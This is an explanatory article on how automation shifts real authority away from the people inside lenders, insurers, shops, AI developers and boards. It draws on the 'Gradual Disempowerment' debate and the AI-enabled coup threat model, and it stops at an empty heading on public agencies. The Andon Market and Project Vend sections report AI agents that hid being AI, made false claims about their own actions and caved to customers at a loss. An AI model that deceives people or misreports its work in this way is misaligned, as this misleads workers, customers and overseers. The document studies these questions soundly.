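# Human control inside institutions that gain power through automation

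## What does it mean for an institution to gain power while its people lose control?

Human control inside automated institutions is a topic in AI governance, the field that studies how societies direct the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). It concerns whether people in firms, public agencies and boards that hand decisions to software can still change what those organisations do. The worry is older than AI, because large bureaucracies have long produced results that no single official chose. AI adds a substitute for human judgement that is cheap enough to use on every case an organisation handles.

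Suppose a lender makes 2,000 small loans a year out of 3,000 applications, and a credit committee of five people reads every file. Over fifty working weeks, the committee reads 60 files a week and spends about ten minutes on each. It rejects some applicants the loan officers recommended and approves some they didn't. Then the lender buys an AI system that scores applications. Costs fall, the lender advertises more widely, and within three years it makes 20,000 loans a year out of 30,000 applications. The committee still meets every week, but now it approves a list of 600 decisions in an hour. That would leave six seconds for each decision, so the members don't review them individually. They read a one-page summary, ask a question or two about arrears, and sign the list.

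The lender is an *institution*, meaning an organised body with rules and roles that acts in its own name, such as a firm, a public agency or a board. Its *outward power* is its ability to change what happens to people and things outside it. Measured by the number of borrowers, that power has grown roughly tenfold, but this is only a loose measure, since a refusal matters more in a town where nobody else will lend.

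*Internal human control* is the extent to which the institution's actions would change if the people inside it judged differently. Suppose one committee member becomes convinced that seasonal farm workers repay better than their uneven payslips suggest, and persuades the other four. Before the automation, the next fruit picker who applies gets the loan. Afterwards, the next fruit picker's application is one line among 600, the summary page does not mention occupations, and the refusal still goes out despite the committee's change of mind.

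The committee's rights have not changed at all. It keeps its *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide, and the lender's rulebook still requires its signature. It has lost *real authority*, which is effective control over which option the institution takes, whoever holds the right to decide. The weekly signature has become *ratification*, the approval of an AI output without a judgement that could have changed it. A conscientious member can ratify too. Someone who studies the summary page with great care is still ratifying if nothing on it could lead to a different decision. (Real authority tends to move for ordinary reasons, such as who has the time and the information.)

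A committee can also be in charge without reading files. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and treats it as relative both to who holds it and to the level at which they hold it. People can keep control over large matters after losing it over small ones. If the committee had stopped reading files but had written the lending rule itself, tested it on last year's applicants, looked at whom it would refuse, and revised it every quarter, its change of mind about farm workers would have reached thousands of people instead of one. In the invented case, however, the software supplier sets the cut-off score and updates it from time to time, and the committee ratifies the updates too.

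Their definition is stricter than internal human control because it also requires success. If all of a loan committee's judgements take effect and every borrower then defaults, the committee has plenty of internal human control but has failed to get what it wanted.

### Power outside, control inside

Outward power and internal human control are separate quantities, and an institution can have much or little of either.

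| | People inside can change what it does | People inside can change very little |
|---|---|---|
| **Much outward power** | A central bank's rate-setting committee, whose members argue, vote and alter the cost of borrowing across a country | The lender after automation |
| **Little outward power** | The lender before automation | A village charity whose trustees pay the same small grants every year under a deed they cannot amend |

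The village charity uses no software, but a dead donor's instructions constrain its trustees as much as a scoring model could. Institutions can also move between the cells along either axis. If a rival took nine-tenths of the automated lender's customers, the lender would have little outward power, and its committee would have no more control than before. If the members of the central bank's committee began to adopt a model's recommended rate without examining it, they would lose internal control while the bank's power over the economy stayed the same.

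An institution's power and its people's control can vary independently, but in the lender's case one change increased its power and reduced its people's control. The committee had spent ten minutes on each file, which limited how many people the lender could serve. At that pace, 600 files a week would have taken the committee a hundred hours. The lender could have kept its old standard of judgement by paying for nine more committees.

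### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

This loss of control matters well beyond one firm. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of their January paper "Gradual Disempowerment", argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state through many ordinary acts of delegation. In their account, this could happen without a sudden crisis or an AI system that seeks power.

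The argument starts from the claim that institutions have served people partly because they needed those people. Firms needed workers, who could leave or strike. Governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, as well as clerks and judges who might refuse an order. Both needed consent, from customers or voters. People therefore had some explicit means of control, such as voting or buying, and also implicit influence because institutions could not easily do without them. Rentier states, which live on oil or other resource income and depend less on their citizens' work, offer some historical support for this claim. They tend to be less answerable to their citizens, though political scientists dispute how much of the difference the income explains.

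The next step is substitution, in which AI becomes a competitive alternative to people in labour and decision-making, and even in art and companionship. This has begun, but the workplace evidence is narrower than the claim. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. The group found workers spending more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand, but no consistent change in the skills the jobs required. A list of duties cannot show whether supervisors are in charge or only approve what the systems decide, and it would also describe the lender's committee as supervisors.

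Competition makes it hard for institutions to avoid replacing people with automated systems. A lender with ten committees has to charge more than a rival with one committee and a scoring system. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, adds an earlier stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, even though their output departs from what people value, important work will depart from human values while humans are still doing some of it. Competitive pressure on firms has been observed, but any claim about how far it will push them to give up judgement as well as drudgery is a forecast.

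Kulveit and colleagues also forecast that once institutions need people less, they will be under less pressure to serve them. Workers would lose income and bargaining power. A government that relied less on its citizens' work and participation would have less reason to respond to them. Losses in one domain would lead to losses in the others, because economic power can be used to gain political and cultural influence, as the tobacco industry once did. Eventually, people would be unable to regain control of the institutions. The paper doesn't estimate how likely this is or when it would happen.

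*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end state that resembles the lender's committee on the scale of a country. People keep their votes and formal authority, but the actual power has moved to automated processes, and each decision that bypasses people leaves them less able to make the next one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which permanent disempowerment requires that people lose both their practical influence and every realistic way of regaining it. Dependence on machines does not amount to disempowerment, since people routinely delegate while keeping the means to change objectives and rules, and neither does a temporary loss of control. The lender is far from meeting that standard, because its committee could, with some trouble and expense, cancel the software contract and start reading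 files again.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the later steps. Jedlička argues that scenarios of this kind include feedback that reinforces the trend but none that slows it. They depict populations sliding towards ruin with little resistance, whereas disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised opposition, from the Luddites who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 to the unions in creative industries that have struck over AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy would shape how AI spreads.

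This is a fair criticism of any forecast that assumes uninterrupted progress toward a worldwide outcome. But a strike works only when the employer needs the strikers, and the argument is that this need will disappear. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance seems most likely to succeed early, while institutions still depend on the people resisting, and nobody has a good estimate of how long that period will last. The people inside a single institution, such as a lender, can also lose control of it even if the wider forecast never comes true in their country.

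### A few in command, or nobody

The lender's automation could end in either of two ways, and its borrowers would have trouble telling them apart. Suppose the scoring system has been refusing nearly everyone in a coastal town. In one outcome, the founder and a data scientist control the settings. The founder decides that the town deserves loans, and within days it is getting them. The credit committee has no real power, but people inside the firm still have plenty of control over the system, all of it held by the founder and the data scientist.

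In the other version, the chief executive also wants the town to get loans, and the data team removes the postcode from the model at her or his request. The refusals continue, because the model retrains every month towards a target return and its remaining inputs, such as an applicant's employer, identify the town nearly as well as the postcode did. The lender no longer has the staff to overrule the refusals one by one, and its agreement with its investors fixes the target. Nobody at the lender can get the town its loans without switching the whole system off. Both firms send out the same letters with the same signatures, so the difference between them shows only when someone tries to change something.

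Forethought, a research organisation, worries about command by a few people. Its paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how military and government leaders could replace their personnel with AI systems loyal only to them, and so no longer need human supporters to seize power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* extends the concern to any small group that chooses the goals of AI systems used across the economy, government and the military.

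Command by nobody has the longer history. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) points out that large bureaucracies, logistics systems and financial networks all depend on people and still produce outcomes that no individual governs. Having humans in the process therefore doesn't prove that humans control it. Chin and colleagues emphasise that people can also lose control without a machine gaining it, because disruption is enough. "Nobody" can be meant literally, as with the lender, whose model has no aims for coastal towns.

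Researchers disagree about which of these outcomes gradual disempowerment would lead to. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on a forum for AI safety researchers, argues that it ends with a few people in power unless the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what the people directing it want. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. The few dozen people at the head of the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of trouble, and they are few enough to bargain with one another. According to the notes, every human could lose power even if the technical problem of alignment has been solved, but this is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

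A reply, *Also very rough response*, argues that the critic's point depends on what "aligned" means. The word often describes a system that does roughly what its developer wants and approves, and according to the reply, this kind of alignment could still leave no human in charge. The reply accepts the critic's point only for a much more demanding kind, such as AI that carried out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

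The question is open for states and whole economies, and the critic is right that the account of how the last powerful people would lose control is still thin. The reply looks stronger for a single firm. The lender's model earns the target return, as its developers intended, but the chief executive still cannot get the town its loans. The investors who collect that return did not choose the refusals and may never hear of them. Any pressure that owners, customers or voters can apply from outside is different from control within the firm.

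The difference affects how to count the lender's 20,000 loans. A tally of human influence by organisation would show the same tenfold rise in both versions of the firm. But that rise belongs to one or two people if the founder is in command, and may not belong to any human if nobody is. Does an institution's influence count as human if its people cannot change its actions? And how can the control that people still have inside it be measured, since the signatures look the same either way?

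## How do people inside an institution lose their say?

The lender's credit committee lost its real authority but kept all its rights. Well before AI, the economists Aghion and Tirole described this kind of loss in ordinary hierarchies and traced it to information in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). A superior who can overrule a subordinate will still let a proposal through if the subordinate knows far more about it and wants roughly the same things. Their examples were shareholders with little control over their boards, and top executives who often approve whatever their divisions send up.

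### A model of who really decides

In the model, a superior has the right to choose one of several projects, or none. The projects look identical at first, and at least one would do serious damage, so choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The superior studies the projects and, with probability *E*, learns what each would bring. A subordinate also studies them and learns this with probability *e*.

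A superior who has learned the answer picks the project they like best and can ignore the subordinate. If only the subordinate has learned it, the subordinate proposes their own favourite project, and the superior accepts because an imperfect project is better than none. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the probability that the superior learns the answer and *e* is the probability that the subordinate does. If neither has learned it, no project goes ahead.

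Studying takes effort, so *E* and *e* depend on what each side stands to gain. Suppose the best project is worth *B* to the superior, who can expect a share α of that value from the subordinate's favourite project. The superior keeps studying until the marginal cost of raising *E* reaches (1 − α*e*)*B*. The subordinate gets a private benefit *b* from their favourite project, and keeps studying until the marginal cost of raising *e* reaches (1 − *E*)*b*. So the superior studies less when the subordinate is capable and shares the superior's aims, and the subordinate studies more when the superior interferes less.

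Trust alone can remove most of the reason to check. When *e* is 0.95, raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the value of checking from 0.525*B* to 0.145*B*.

Overload has a similar effect. A superior with many subordinates has to divide the same attention among them, so *E* falls for each one. The subordinates can see that the superior is too busy to interfere much, so they expect fewer reversals and put in more work, which raises *e*. Both changes increase their real authority. Aghion and Tirole conclude that it is always best for a firm to be somewhat overloaded, meaning that it has more subordinates than would be best if their behaviour stayed the same. The firm accepts some loss of control in return for the subordinates' extra initiative.

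### A committee with 1,000 claims

Now suppose the subordinate is an AI system that advises an insurer's claims committee. The committee has 100 hours a month and needs one hour to judge each disputed claim. The AI can recommend a well-founded decision on 95% of claims, so *e* is 0.95.

| Claims a month | Committee has judged the claim (*E*) | AI has real authority, (1 − *E*)*e* | Neither has an answer |
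|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 1% | about 94% | about 5% |

At 1,000 claims, the AI has real authority in about 86% of them, though no rule has changed and the committee still signs every decision. More than half of that shift happens by the time the caseload has doubled.

This example is an illustration, not a finding. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that theories of this kind largely predate modern AI and do not consider an AI as one of the decision-makers. Software has no private benefit to pursue and does not study harder when people leave it alone, so the insurer gets volume but none of the extra initiative that made overload worthwhile in the original model. The hour per claim is invented, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats how many AI agents one expert can oversee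 reliably without excessive fatigue as an open question.

The 86% includes decisions that the committee would have agreed with. If the committee would have agreed with the AI nine times out of ten, it would have settled about 85 of the 855 claims that the AI settles each month differently. The committee could reduce that number by choosing which claims to read. Across all 1,000 claims, the AI's recommendation would differ from the committee's choice in about 95, few enough to read in 100 hours. But somebody has to find those 95. If the AI sorts the claims, the committee depends on it to flag its own mistakes, and whoever writes the sorting rule has more influence than the people who read the files.

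### Pressures besides overload

Competition makes review more expensive because delay loses more sales. Aghion and Tirole work out a case in which the superior starts checking a proposal only after it arrives, and loses sales until the check is done. Suppose checking takes a week on average and the subordinate's choice is worth 90% as much as the superior's own. Ignoring interest, their formula implies that the superior should approve the proposal without checking it if a rival will make the product obsolete within nine weeks. If the subordinate's choice is worth only 50% as much as the superior's, the limit drops to one week.

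In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) share the view in "Gradual Disempowerment" that competition pushes firms to automate. They expect the pressure to build until replacing human managers seems inevitable even to people who never meant to give up authority, but they offer no data for this. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* adds a simulation in which institutions that bypass people lose the capacity to restore human judgement within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some safeguards. These time spans depend on the equations its author chose, and no field evidence supports them.

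There is also some evidence of people keeping their real authority. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, evaluated two algorithms in an inspections department. Both predicted much better than the existing method, but the inspectors often overrode them, partly to serve other aims of the organisation, and outcomes did not improve. A firm with similar results would have a commercial reason to take that authority away, since it would be paying for judgement that brought no measurable gain. But in the model Espinal Maya (2026) describes in *From Automation to Augmentation*, a firm may also have a commercial reason not to delegate to a better AI, because its employees would then put less effort into their own judgement.

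People can also lose their say before a decision reaches them, if an AI drafts the options and summarises the facts. Political scientists call this agenda control. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even while managers keep the right to sign off. For the claims committee, counting hours therefore overstates *E*, because members who spend a full hour on a summary learn only what it contains.

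Park also examined how much the vendor's settings limit what a system will recommend. Park gave 20 two-option management decisions to OpenAI's GPT, to Anthropic's Claude, and to Meta's Llama before and after alignment, the extra training that steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty. After this training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. GPT and Claude were at least as rigid.

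Park's mathematics suggests why better prompts may not help. On a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, a system that recommends one option 90% of the time must move 0.51 units to reach even odds, and one that recommends it 99% of the time must move 1.61. Training by a vendor the committee has never met limits how far the system can move, so that vendor may hold some of the authority over the committee's decisions. The experiments used invented scenarios and did not test whether managers follow such recommendations.

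In larger organisations, the summary may pass through several models and people. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes a chain in which one model produces a forecast, another turns it into a narrative, analysts select the supporting evidence, and an executive committee approves the spending. Warnings attached to the forecast can disappear along the way. This also happens without AI. The executives may already have exercised their authority by approving the objectives and thresholds that the system applies.

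Cutting the posts of people who used to exercise judgement may have little immediate effect, even though it seems the most direct way to remove their judgement. If the insurer's committee loses half its hours while handling 1,000 claims, the AI's share rises only from about 86% to about 90%. People had already lost most of the control, which is probably why their posts looked dispensable. The cut matters more later, because it removes the people who could have taken the work back, along with their skills.

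So far, such cuts seem uncommon. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of firms used AI to assist with tasks, while reductions in employment were rare, at 2%. Employment tended to fall where firms had deployed AI in whole business functions, but headcounts do not show which jobs involved judgement. Technology companies have also been cutting middle managers, a trend known as "the flattening". According to Fair Observer's *The Impact of Automation on Corporate Decision-Making* (2024), these companies had hired many of them during the pandemic boom, so automation is not the only possible cause.

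### Why managers might report less

The same article quotes Pinar Yildirim, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, as saying that automation makes managers' communication with top executives less informative. The claim comes from a theoretical model in *Strategic Automation and Decision-making Authority* (Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim, 2019), not from observations of managers.

In the model, an executive divides investment between an established division, such as petrol cars, and a new one, such as electric cars. The new division's manager knows the state of its market and wants more investment than the executive would choose. Automation makes a division's output steadier and so less dependent on how investment is divided. An executive who keeps the investment decision therefore automates the new division, where the manager's private knowledge matters most. Both then want to invest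 less there, but the amount the executive wants falls further. This widens their disagreement, so the manager has more reason to exaggerate and the executive has more reason to discount the manager's reports.

The loss of information can be modest. Consider a model with two divisions of equal size and a manager who cares half as much about the other division's profit as about their own. Before automation, the executive can infer from the manager's most optimistic report only that demand is in the top two-thirds of the possible range. After the executive automates half of the new division's tasks, this widens to the top 73%. The value of perfect information about the new division's market also falls by two-thirds, so the executive loses less by not knowing.

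The result applies to firms where the executive keeps the decision. Where the manager decides, the firm automates the established division instead, and the manager and executive come to disagree less. But at intermediate levels of conflict, more automation leads the executive to take the decision back. The manager then loses influence because machines have taken over work lower down, even though the manager's own job has not been automated. In this model, control passes to one person at the top rather than disappearing.

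Aghion and Tirole identify another reason for managers to keep quiet. Let β be the share of a manager's private benefit that survives when the superior chooses, and let *e* be the manager's chance of finding the answer. A manager without the right to decide gains from informing the superior only if β is greater than *e*. Suppose β is 0.6, and an AI assistant raises *e* from 0.5 to 0.8. The manager used to gain by sharing early information, but now does better by withholding it and relying on the superior's ignorance.

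### When AI informs the superior

Superiors can use AI too, and anything that helps them judge cases raises *E*. If a research tool cut the claims committee's time per claim from an hour to six minutes, with no loss of quality, the committee could judge all 1,000 claims and the AI's real authority would fall to zero. If the tool only halved the time, *E* would rise to 0.2 and the AI's share would fall to 76%. If the insurer then took on 2,000 claims, the AI's share would return to 86%. The committee gains control only if the time per claim falls faster than the number of claims grows.

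The committee must also still want to check. In the model's earlier figures, the value of checking falls by 72% when α rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The effort of checking would have to fall by more than that before the committee checked more often than it used to. The information must also be able to contradict the recommendation. If the system that recommends refusing a claim also writes the six-minute briefing, its mistakes are likely to appear in both, and *E* may not have risen at all. A separate tool that looks for reasons to pay the claim would give the committee more control.

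Senior people use AI, but for little time each week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that more than two-thirds of top executives used AI regularly, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Makridis, in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, found that just over 40% of senior leaders in the United States were frequent users by early 2026, compared with just over 20% of employees without management duties. This gap is consistent with AI informing superiors more than subordinates, but leaders may be using it for tasks that don't inform them, such as polishing emails. Neither survey establishes whether AI changed anyone's decision.

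There is little direct evidence on where decisions moved. Espinal Maya's review of 120 papers on human-centred workplaces found only 14 that dealt with who has the authority to make decisions. Theoretical predictions conflict. *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) describes a phase in which effective AI systems centralise decisions and reduce autonomy in most jobs, but not in the jobs of people who manage the AI.

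The closest measurement points in the opposite direction. Lehmann (2026), in *HR analytics*, compared Swiss organisations that analyse personnel data systematically with organisations that do not. Those that do had delegated more of both their operational and strategic decisions. Lehmann had expected effects in both directions, because analytics can replace a local manager's knowledge but can also add to it and make delegation safer.

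This is good evidence that data tools don't always concentrate the right to decide. But it covers personnel analytics in one country, much of which is simpler than current AI systems. It also measures who holds decision rights, and in the insurer's case those rights never moved. If headquarters gives branch managers the right to hire, the organisation counts as more decentralised, even if every manager appoints whichever candidate the software ranks first.

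## Which firms and boards already leave decisions to AI?

At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna hired the staff, chose the stock and set the prices. Andon Labs, the startup behind the shop, rented the premises for three years and provided a $100,000 budget, a company card and an internet connection. Luna's instructions were to open a shop there and run it profitably, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna runs on Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and works through security cameras, email and a phone line. A post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, lists what Luna had done after 13 days, including making deals to sell goods on consignment and starting a book club.

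Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* describes Luna as doing this work independently. The company also found that Luna hid that it was an AI from some job applicants when it judged that telling them would make them harder to hire. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, also reports that Luna made false statements about what it had done in the shop and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The entry is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence for the details.

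### Who fired the shop worker?

In August 2026, articles such as Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026) reported that the shop's AI boss had fired a worker. Andon Labs said it knew of no earlier case of an AI boss firing a human employee.

The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, a rate at which the third late arrival would usually come by about the fourth shift. But the handbook had dropped out of Luna's working memory, and Luna had told staff not to worry if they were late.

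Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), which summarises Time's report, describes what happened next. A member of Andon Labs' team asked Luna to find and review the handbook. Luna then advised the human manager to issue a formal warning. The team member replied that the worker had already received several warnings offline, and that he had asked the worker to think about whether the job was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal only after this reply. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

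People had most of the control over this decision. If nobody had mentioned the handbook, the worker would probably have kept the job longer, and the reviewers could have rejected Luna's advice. The AI may even have approved a conclusion a person had already reached, which would reverse the usual roles. Andon Labs acknowledged that its input was a "leading question". It could test how much the wording mattered by giving a fresh copy of Luna the same attendance record with a neutral question.

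Luna's prices and stock are better evidence of delegation than the firing. Fortune (2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, describes its businesses as having zero human "decision-makers". But a human decision-maker is anyone whose judgement can change what the institution does, and in August the shop had at least one, who worked for Andon Labs and not behind the counter. The shop's workers have far less say, and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that some of them found working under an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". Andon Labs is their formal employer and guarantees their pay, so that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

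The shop has very little power over anyone outside it. Luna had hired three employees before the dismissal, according to Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*. The shop lost almost $40,000 in five months, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), a Ukrainian article that also draws on Time. At that rate, a $100,000 budget would last about a year, with two years left on the lease. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. The company does gain from the attention, but it also disclosed that it had to remind Luna to act, which made the story less dramatic.

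### Customers who talked the shopkeeper round

Andon Labs had already helped Anthropic with a smaller experiment, Project Vend, which put an AI in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. The AI was a modified version of Claude named Claudius. It could order goods through a web browser, take requests from Anthropic employees in a chat channel, and ask human contract workers to stock a small fridge, as Tech.co's *Anthropic AI Claude Pretended It Was Human During Experiment* explains. By Anthropic's account, Claudius lost money and once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Employees also goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

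Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found similar trouble with the company's other agents, which regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. One agent offered a customer credits at its happy-hour price, which amounted to a loan on terrible terms.

In these businesses, some of the control passed to the customers. Anyone who could keep a conversation going with Claudius had a chance of changing its prices, which is more influence than shoppers normally have and more than the owners intended. Dividing the shop's decisions between its staff and its software would leave out the customers' influence.

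### A company for an AI to run

Skyfall AI, a startup founded by former Microsoft researchers, announced in July 2026 that it would spend up to $1 million to buy a small software or online retail company that already has customers. Its AI would set the prices, run the marketing and customer support, and manage the company's money and daily operations. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that people would keep only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the acquisition documents, setting up the bank accounts and filing taxes. Those duties would not let anyone change a price or refund a customer, though Skyfall, as the owner, could presumably still switch the software off.

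The software simulates thousands of possible decisions and their later effects on the business. According to Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, the founders first tested their AI on *RollerCoaster Tycoon*, a computer game about running a theme park. In BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026), the chief executive, Sam Pasupalak, says the company seeks to automate every part of every business on Earth.

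Skyfall aims to double the acquired company's revenue within six months. Even if it had bought a company on the day of the announcement, that period would run until January 2027, so the plan is not yet evidence of what an AI executive can do. The target is also a poor test of judgement, because a firm can raise its revenue by selling at a loss, as Claudius did with tungsten cubes. Skyfall has promised to document the experiment publicly, including any failures. Profits and refunds would be more informative than sales.

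The results so far count against one step in the argument of "Gradual Disempowerment", that competition will push firms to replace people. A rival has little reason to copy a shop that loses $8,000 a month. But these losses occurred under Claude Sonnet 3.7 at the start of Project Vend and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at Andon Market, and newer models may do better. Petersson expects AI bosses to become common soon, and worries that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly.

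### The companies that build AI

AI developers have far more outward power than Andon Labs, and they now use AI to write much of their own software. In May 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase, according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). At Google, the share of new code that AI generates rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and has since reached 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that the share is at least 65% at Snap, which makes Snapchat. It also reports that Meta expected 65% of the engineers in some teams to use AI for more than three-quarters of their code in the first half of 2026.

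These percentages measure how much of the code AI drafts, which is weak evidence of who decides what the code should do. A developer who specifies a feature, tests it and rejects the bad versions still controls it, even if AI wrote every line. The share of code changes that need human input is a more useful measure. In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

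That leaves about 12% of changes in which AI may have decided the details alone. The true share of delegated decisions could be higher or lower, because "steering" a change could mean designing it carefully or typing one line of instructions. Changes also differ in importance, and a single edit to how a model learns can matter more than a thousand routine repairs. Still, Google's products reach billions of people, so a small share of its decisions could easily affect more people than everything Luna has done.

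Human developers at Google review the code that AI generates, but this has become harder to sustain. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes how one Google team's bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. The insurer's claims committee had the same problem. If Google's developers had kept writing as much code by hand while the AI share rose from 25% to 75%, the total would have tripled, and the same hours of review would have left a third as much time for each line. They probably write less by hand now, which frees some time for review, but the share of code that AI writes doesn't show whether it frees enough.

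It is also unclear how much power the developers have gained from this automation. In a report that Anthropic commissioned, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance with coding, though with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and that the company was about to sell shares to the public. Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its code.

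### Boards that prepare and boards that ratify

Company directors mostly use AI for paperwork. It mainly summarises board papers and tidies up minutes, according to Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers around 30,000 board meetings a year in 25 countries (quoted in Birchall, *Bots in the boardroom*, 2026). Lloyds Banking Group was the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed firms, to acknowledge using an AI agent for boardroom work. Its directors and executives reportedly use the agent to plan agendas and analyse material before meetings.

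A board that uses AI to prepare can still merely ratify decisions, depending on what the directors are able to question. One director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks an AI to argue against every deal. This probably increases the directors' control, because it gives the board objections that perhaps nobody at the table wanted to raise. An AI summary that left out the decisive paragraph would reduce their control. McEnteggart knows a director who has started asking questions they never asked before, which is at least a sign of preparation. The example would be more convincing if the questions had changed a decision.

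Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a deadlock, which is usually the chair's job. If the directors agreed beforehand to accept the AI's recommendation, the AI had authority over that item despite having no seat or vote. If a director instead changed sides after considering the AI's argument, a person still decided, though the minutes could record the same result in both cases.

Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs. Of the directors, 49% said their board was reviewing which decisions people should continue to make. That figure doesn't show which decisions boards have already left to AI. Mark Freebairn, who leads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, knows of boards that have given an AI both a seat and a vote, but calls this "very uncommon".

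The best-known example is Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, whose assets UNN's *AI model becomes a member of the board of directors* puts at $81 billion. The fund made SKAI, an AI system, an independent board member with voting rights, according to its *First in the Region* (2025). SKAI draws on material that includes the board's decisions since 2008, so it may favour what the board has done before. It took part in its first meeting, chaired by the prime minister, in October 2025, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The fund's chief executive says SKAI voted on every item.

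One vote on a board gives little direct control. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a stock exchange notice, reports that the board has eight human members. If they and SKAI each have one vote and a simple majority decides, SKAI's vote can change the result only when the people split four to four. SKAI's analysis could have much more influence than its vote if the other directors rely on that analysis, and voting records would not show this influence.

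Kazakhstan's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, and SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. Mondaq's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors* considers whether the appointment could expose the board's decisions to challenge in court. If so, even decisions that every human director agreed on could be challenged.

Giving an AI a board seat or a job title may also change how carefully people check its work. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) describes an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group. They gave 1,200 human resources and finance managers identical documents and told each manager that the author was an AI tool, an AI employee named ALEX-3 or a human employee. Among managers at companies that already list AI agents on their organisational charts, the "AI employee" label reduced error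 detection by 16% compared with the "AI tool" label.

Managers who read the AI employee's documents were also 44% more likely to send the work to someone else for review instead of checking it themselves. Passing work on can be sensible if the next person examines it, but a board may have nobody to pass it to. The experiment studied managers, not directors, so it doesn't establish what directors who work with SKAI do, but it is a reason to describe such a system as a tool.

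### How far delegation has gone

No powerful institution among these cases has handed its main decisions to AI. Delegation is widest in businesses small enough for their owners to absorb the losses, but even there it is incomplete and depends on the decision. Luna could set any price, but it did not dismiss anyone until a person had asked the right questions. Google can likewise leave a routine repair to an AI while its executives choose which products to build.

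The known cases also tend to be ones that organizations chose to publicize. Andon Labs and Skyfall announced their experiments, and Samruk-Kazyna presented SKAI to Kazakhstan's president at a technology forum. A lender whose committee signs 600 decisions in an hour has no reason to announce anything, and its members may believe they are still deciding. Large firms could already work this way without appearing in any of these reports.

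## What has automation done to discretion in public agencies?

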